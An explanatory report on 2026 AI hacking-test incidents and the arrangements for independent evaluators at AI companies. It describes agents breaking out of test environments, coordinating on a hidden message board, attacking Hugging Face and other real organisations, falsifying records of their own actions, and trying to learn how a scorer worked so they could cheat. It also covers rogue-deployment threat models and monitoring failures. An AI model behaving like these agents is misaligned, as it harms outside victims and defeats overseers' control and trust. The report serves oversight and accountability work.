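In *AuditBench*, the agent found the same 14 behaviours in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, averaged across the tools. The groups differed only in how the researchers had planted the behaviours and trained the models not to confess, so a team's score on one kind of planted flaw is a poor guide to its chance of finding a natural one. Comparisons between tools may not carry over either, since no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group.

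Low scores on easy flaws are still useful. If an auditor misses a model that makes no effort to hide its sabotage, a developer has good reason not to rely on that auditor to find subtler flaws.

A developer could also test a team on natural flaws that the developer has already repaired. The pharmacy company could give new testers the version of its assistant from before the first repair and see whether they discover the novel trick without being told about it. The company would know the right answer without having planted a flaw. The testers would probably still look better than they are, because a flaw that has already been found is likely to be easier to find than one everybody has missed.

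## The test incidents of 2026

Tests of hacking ability are riskier than audits for planted flaws, because the model has to attack something and can harm people outside the experiment. Between April and July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) went beyond the simulated networks built for such tests and targeted real organisations. In each case someone should have contained the agents, told them what they could attack, watched what they did and warned anyone they harmed. OpenAI had all four jobs in one test. In others, a developer shared them with a contractor, and the two misunderstood each other about whether the agents could reach the internet.

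### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one specific weakness. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company ran the tasks on its own systems and switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the models off the internet. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

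Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and there are 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They reached the internet through a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent this.

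| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advise that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the shared service crashes, staff discover that agents have taken control of it. They shut it down and rebuild it |
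| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
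| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The June decision is easier to excuse, since the alert concerned suspicious network activity during a hacking test, where some such activity is normal. By 5 July the staff knew that agents had taken over a service they were only supposed to download software from. The staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

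Several alerts worked, so better detection would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. It now wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anyone who wants to continue would therefore have to show that the alarm is false, which nobody had to do on 27 June. OpenAI also promises to specify who can decide to stop a test. It says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it designed that monitoring after learning what to look for.

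### Irregular's tests for three developers

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records for similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. All six runs involved test environments operated by Irregular, a contractor whose clients, according to EDRM (2026), include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

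In the most serious incident, Irregular invented a company for Claude to attack, but a real company's website had the same name. Claude had trouble reaching the invented company, attacked the real one and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

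Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These explanations call for different remedies. If someone at Irregular left the connection on by accident, a technical check would have caught it. If Irregular's engineers wanted the connection and Anthropic assumed there wasn't one, the companies needed a clearer written agreement. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the access unintentional but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need the internet. In either case, an engineer at one of the companies could have tried to open an outside website from inside the environment before the first run.

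For about three months, nobody noticed what had happened. Irregular says such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what happens in a hacking test, because the models are supposed to be attacking something. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

Random spot checks would have been nearly useless. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. But these runs weren't supposed to involve the internet, so a program could have checked for any connection to an outside address, even if the attack otherwise looked normal. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec says in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’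 in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling the service.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta disclosed a similar breach the following week, and EDRM reports that Irregular attributed it to the same fault. OpenAI and Irregular both say the victims in these tests have been told, but neither says who told them or when.

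Because the three developers used the same contractor, one fault could affect all of them. The arrangement also let a warning from one client reach another within two days. The public waited longer for Irregular's account, which the company held back until its clients had made their own statements. In The Record, the computer scientist Alan Woodward criticises the account for giving no dates, no names of people responsible for the repairs and no criteria outsiders could use to check them. The Record also notes that it omits the total number of incidents. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

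Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for a developer, because it can refuse to hand over a model until it has checked the environment. But Anthropic can't repair an environment that Irregular also rents to other companies, and outsiders have to rely on Irregular to tell them whether it has been fixed.

### AISI's runs with an open connection

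AISI, the UK government institute, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had also disabled some safety filters. According to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), AISI's instructions listed the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the wider internet.

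AISI made 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, Cyber Daily reports. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 actions, including the use of an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. Most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026).

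AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its findings the next day. A spokesperson told The Record that AISI had notified the people and platforms affected. AISI therefore monitored its agents far more effectively than Irregular did, but it wrote much looser limits than the circumstances called for. It started these runs four days after OpenAI publicly described what agents did to Hugging Face. Scientific American reports that AISI hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe.

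The table compares the incidents for which there is a reasonably full account.

| | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Anthropic's runs with Irregular | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the test environment | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
| Who set the limits | OpenAI | Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular the scenario | AISI |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open deliberately |
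| Who noticed | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI later linked it to its agents | Anthropic, up to three months later | AISI, within three days |
| Who told the victims | OpenAI, a week after the last attack | Anthropic, three days after identifying the incidents | AISI |

### New rules for outside tests

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, including those with outside partners. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check its contractors' environments more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

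On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would examine how to identify risky tests, agree on their scope and decide whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolating the agents, protecting passwords and other credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and notifying people when something goes wrong. The recent incidents involved failures in most of these areas. A stopping rule could have required Irregular's system to end a run as soon as an agent contacted an address outside the simulation.

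The review could also give OpenAI more power over independent tests. An institute that wants to know what a real attacker could do may need internet access and a model without filters, and OpenAI plans to assess requests for both. OpenAI can legitimately refuse if the test environment is unsafe, but it could also cite safety to avoid an embarrassing test. Publishing the conditions for approval would limit this discretion. A developer could promise internet access to any institute that limits which addresses agents can reach and has someone on duty who can stop the run.

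Anthropic adds that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm. Writing them takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't replace containment, as the Hugging Face breach shows. ExploitGym's instructions required agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents spent days looking for ways around that rule.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked two outside non-profits that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, according to Fortune (2026).

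The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together and whether ExploitGym had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's investigation, its planned repairs and the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' first messages in May and their later attack on OpenAI's systems.

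The investigators could therefore study the agents in detail, but not the people in charge of them. The decision to let a run continue on 27 June fell within the period under investigation, but the investigation's questions did not cover it, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI. METR had wanted inquiries of this kind to go further. According to The Decoder, METR proposed tracing misbehaviour back to a model's training and checking whether the developer's remedies would work. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

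OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned this selection, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They reported that the evidence was still incomplete and returned for another two days in mid-August. It was not until this third visit that they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which was to include every ExploitGym run in the period that mentioned the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

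The investigators also had a copy of the message board, so they could test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other outsiders could use this method when a developer selects the evidence, if they can get a second record of the same events.

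About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their reasoning, these agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. No transcript showed an agent trying to alert a human, and an automated search found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small experiments.

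OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, but METR and Redwood describe a different motive. They found that many agents could already produce the secret text that proved success, but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject it as cheating. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed this motive.

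The investigators are less sure of their findings than readers might assume from these numbers. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages, but in one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. They also couldn't question the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

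OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This tells readers more than a report that doesn't mention redactions, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

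Besides the deletions, the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They write in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by its main conclusions.

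A reader can't tell which sentences would have been sharper without those concerns. The footnote is still useful evidence, because it comes from people who had good access, took no fee and were willing to contradict OpenAI about the motive. Even unpaid, they needed future cooperation. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less to lose, but the embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September would still depend on the companies' consent.

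Mother Jones calls the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair, but the criticism applies more to the terms the investigators worked under than to their work. Without the return visits, they would have based their conclusions on fewer than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw. When they began, they had no guarantee of being invited back or of seeing more evidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back, and the investigators deserve some for pointing out the gaps.

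### Whether outsiders could have found out

The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz thinks incidents like these show how little outsiders can check. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, he credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting what happened, but argues that nobody outside the laboratories had any way to discover, reproduce or verify it.

Hugging Face is a partial exception. It detected the intrusion, cut the agents off and announced the incident before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. It later published a technical account, which Fortune (2026) discusses, and METR and Redwood could compare its date for the end of the attack with their transcripts. But Hugging Face couldn't read the agents' reasoning or learn from its own records that OpenAI had let an earlier run continue. Most organisations would also be less likely than Hugging Face to notice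 an intruder. Neither of the victims Anthropic first reached had noticed one. Irregular, also outside the laboratories, had access to its own logs and still missed the attacks, so outsiders need time and tools to examine records as well as permission to see them.

The developers can reply that they disclosed the incidents themselves. Anthropic's case is the strongest, because it searched 141,006 runs before any victim had complained. It also published unflattering details, such as Claude Opus 4.7 continuing an attack after recognising that the target was real. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off powerful products. That seems unlikely because the incidents made the companies' security look bad, though a company that admits a failure can still benefit if people come away thinking its model is powerful.

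The order of events makes voluntary disclosure look less dependable. Hugging Face announced its incident on 16 July, OpenAI identified its own role on 20 July, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which alerted OpenAI to a further breach. OpenAI's internal alert on 19 July might have started the same sequence without Hugging Face, but nobody had found the April incidents before Anthropic searched for them. A public count includes only incidents that someone detected and decided to publish, so the number of others is unknown.

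Holz is therefore right about most of what mattered, although a well-defended victim can discover part of it. Disclosure shows that a developer was willing to admit to the incidents it found, but not that it found them all. In July Anthropic said it was discussing a review by METR that would include access to "all transcripts" and the ability to run the relevant models. If that means the transcripts of all 141,006 runs and not just the six, METR could check whether three is the right number.

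## Evaluators embedded inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before those incidents came to light, the non-profit METR had already assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much closer access. The companies and their evaluators then had to agree on which records the evaluators could read, which employees they could question and how much they could publish.

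### METR's pilot with four companies

Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR assessed each company's use of AI rather than a particular product, so it didn't have to wait for a launch. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

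METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR drew on its own tests, evidence from the companies, and a separate exercise, started by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which an embedded red team worked with the company.

METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially within months. The July breach of Hugging Face fits this forecast fairly well, since OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board for weeks. However, those agents were in a test that OpenAI had started.

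METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

In a single sentence at the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important. It acknowledges that companies had it remove several "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mark these removals. Readers can therefore expect METR to disclose redactions that undermine a conclusion, but not those that make a company's problem seem less striking.

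Companies could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, until they approved their information for publication. All four named companies stayed. But if eight companies joined a later exercise on these terms, and three of the four that got worrying private reports left, the public report would cover five companies and only one worrying case.

METR offered the silent exit partly to protect its relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it seldom fought redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, which a regulator or large customer would probably have wanted most. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

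### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as thezvi recounts. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters, and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies also promised independent evaluation in the White House Accord at the end of the month.

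This was a large step up from earlier practice, which OpenAI described in its survey answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Outside testers of its o3 model received early versions and the final candidates for launch, and OpenAI reported on their findings "where possible and relevant". Those testers examined the model, while someone with an employee's access could also find out how the company had trained it, which warnings staff had discussed and why they had dropped a test.

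Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that September, calling for control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In October METR added more specific proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

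The conditions depend on each other. An evaluator who controls what she publishes but has seen only what the company selected may still mislead readers. If she has seen everything but can't publish until six months after a launch, her report comes too late to affect it.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

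METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but they can challenge these in public.
3. Those in the third, such as METR, have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

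SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Anthropic has a reason to start cautiously with an organisation it doesn't know well, but an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to please Anthropic with its first report, the one Anthropic has to approve.

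In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Accenture therefore benefits if customers trust the model Faculty is evaluating.

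OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, have tested OpenAI's models before. The others are Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools. The first table shows what each evaluator examines and what it can see.

| Arrangement | Scope and duration | Access to models, data and staff |
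|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices; from October 2026 | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with the three exclusions above |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | More limited than METR's; the companies were still working out details in the autumn |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them; six people for four months | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records; approved staff |
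| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of its monitors, depends on further talks | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents; researchers who can provide context |
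| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The second covers money, other ties and publication.

| Arrangement | Payment and other ties | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR takes no payment, but AI companies give it free use of their models | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
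| Anthropic and Faculty | Accenture's partnership with Anthropic | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Earlier joint research | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | As at Anthropic | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
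| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

METR has much narrower terms at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It can set its own priorities within the one training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. The run OpenAI chose is its largest to date, so it isn't an easy case. METR may find more by studying one important run closely than by skimming many, but it won't be able to tell readers whether the other runs had the same problems.

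Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious of the OpenAI assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions that Apollo will investigate: whether training rewarded models for subverting their controls, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Six people working for four months gives the assessment roughly 500 working days, compared with a combined 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

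OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold data merely for being unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo may find that promise hard to check, since a damaging training record is usually also confidential.

Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI's staff find and correct unwanted behaviour during training, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. The arrangement is cooperative, and it is useful if OpenAI doesn't present it as an independent check.

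Transluce has published the terms that most help readers judge the results. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it explains that it can request more access during the six-week pilot and that OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also record its working conditions in a standard format from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare assessments by different organisations.

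Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. If that model deceived its users far more often than the ones on sale, the public report couldn't include the finding. Transluce would give it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but not of OpenAI. The committee receives the full report and also hears disputes over access and redactions.

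### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo also has a special rule for what it learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer on OpenAI's approved list tells an Apollo researcher that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it kept raising false alarms. The researcher can't put this in the report as is, but has two ways to make it publishable.

1. She can look for other evidence. If the monitor's logs have a two-week gap, Apollo has established the fact independently and can publish it, subject to the usual redactions.
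2. She can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, an official statement that confirms what the engineer said. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can publish the information.

If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo has to leave it out. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting such a rule. The engineer may have misunderstood what happened, or the researcher may have misunderstood the engineer, and an evaluator shouldn't publish hearsay as a finding. Journalists also look for a second source, but that source doesn't usually have to be the company they are investigating. An evaluator's only alternative to confirmation from OpenAI is evidence in records that OpenAI may not have agreed to share.

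A reader who learns that OpenAI declined an attestation won't know why. The engineer's story may have been false, true but embarrassing, or true but a trade secret. Apollo could help by reporting how many statements OpenAI declined and what they were about. Readers would learn much more from "OpenAI confirmed 13 of 15 statements and declined two about monitoring" than from "OpenAI declined some attestations".

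The rule may also discourage employees from talking. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a monitor was off, OpenAI learns that someone mentioned it, and if only four approved employees knew, it can quickly guess who. Employees outside the approved list have even less privacy. If one of them approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, but OpenAI would still learn that a worried engineer wanted to talk. METR's proposal for private interviews would address this problem better than an attestation can.

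### The dispute over access and publication

On 5 October, less than a month after Amodei and Altman had made their pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over publication, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic had reportedly changed its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced METR's terms. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

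Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Both statements fit the terms the companies later announced, but they don't rule out that the companies had asked for more control earlier in the month.

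Trade secrets are a concern because METR works with both companies, and an evaluator who has spent four months reading OpenAI's training records knows things that Anthropic would find valuable. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's published protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. A ban on simultaneous work protects secrets with modest drawbacks if it applies to individuals, but a ban on whole organisations would force METR to choose between the two companies, and few other groups have its experience. Having an employee watch interviews would make staff less candid.

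Most of the criticism after 16 November concerned OpenAI's pledge of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Transluce, one of the four, says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

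The omission of Slack matters because old messages would show who at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board before the July breach and whom they told. The messages would also contain salary complaints, legal advice and details of unreleased products, so OpenAI has reasons not to hand over everything. It could, for example, let evaluators search the channels where staff discuss safety incidents.

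OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who co-wrote the company's 2024 account of its red teaming and now leads its work on assurances, said the evaluators would get deep access to the tools and models most important to the safety claims they were testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of resources that includes source code, training data and discussions with researchers. This is far more access than outside testers had in 2025, but less than Altman promised. The lack of standards doesn't explain the gap, because Anthropic had announced broader access for METR a month earlier, also without standards.

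OpenAI made the dispute more bitter by dismissing three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had left by early October. All three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, thezvi reports, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which according to thezvi means they shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety.

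Balesni writes that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had already promised. He says nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon.

Even if OpenAI is right about the breach, the dismissals will probably make approved engineers say less when they aren't sure whether they may describe a training problem. OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving approved staff a written list of subjects they can discuss and promising not to punish anyone who stays within it.

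### Whether evaluators lend the companies legitimacy

Some critics have a more basic objection, which better terms would only partly answer. A company looks more responsible as soon as it announces that respected safety researchers are working in its offices, even though they haven't found out anything yet. The researchers may not report for months, and then only on a small part of what the company does. In the meantime, customers, investors and legislators may assume that somebody independent is monitoring the company.

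Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, comes close to this argument. It objects to the companies and evaluators calling the assessments "collaborations", and argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators investigate. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The timing gives the objection some force, because a company facing such a lawsuit has an obvious use for outside assessors, whatever they find.

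Scale is also a problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners backed by decades of practice, while METR has six people at Anthropic. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point holds for any small team. Any problem the six find is real, but finding none is weak evidence about the records they didn't reach, as with any red team whose detection rate is unknown.

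The best argument for embedding evaluators is that people working inside a company can learn things that nobody outside can. METR published such a result on 5 November, within weeks of the pledges, in a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff had worked on the report from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models and interviews with employees. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded programme and had started well before it. The report is nevertheless the closest example so far of what an embedded evaluator might produce.

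METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

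Outsiders couldn't have made this estimate using only the models on sale. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once without any change in the general rate. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher partly because it included newer models.

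METR also treated the evidence with some independence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't mean an equally faster company. Because METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it could also compare it with the public one. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

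Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said she thought, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy. If it does, METR's access will have helped make the company answer for a specific commitment.

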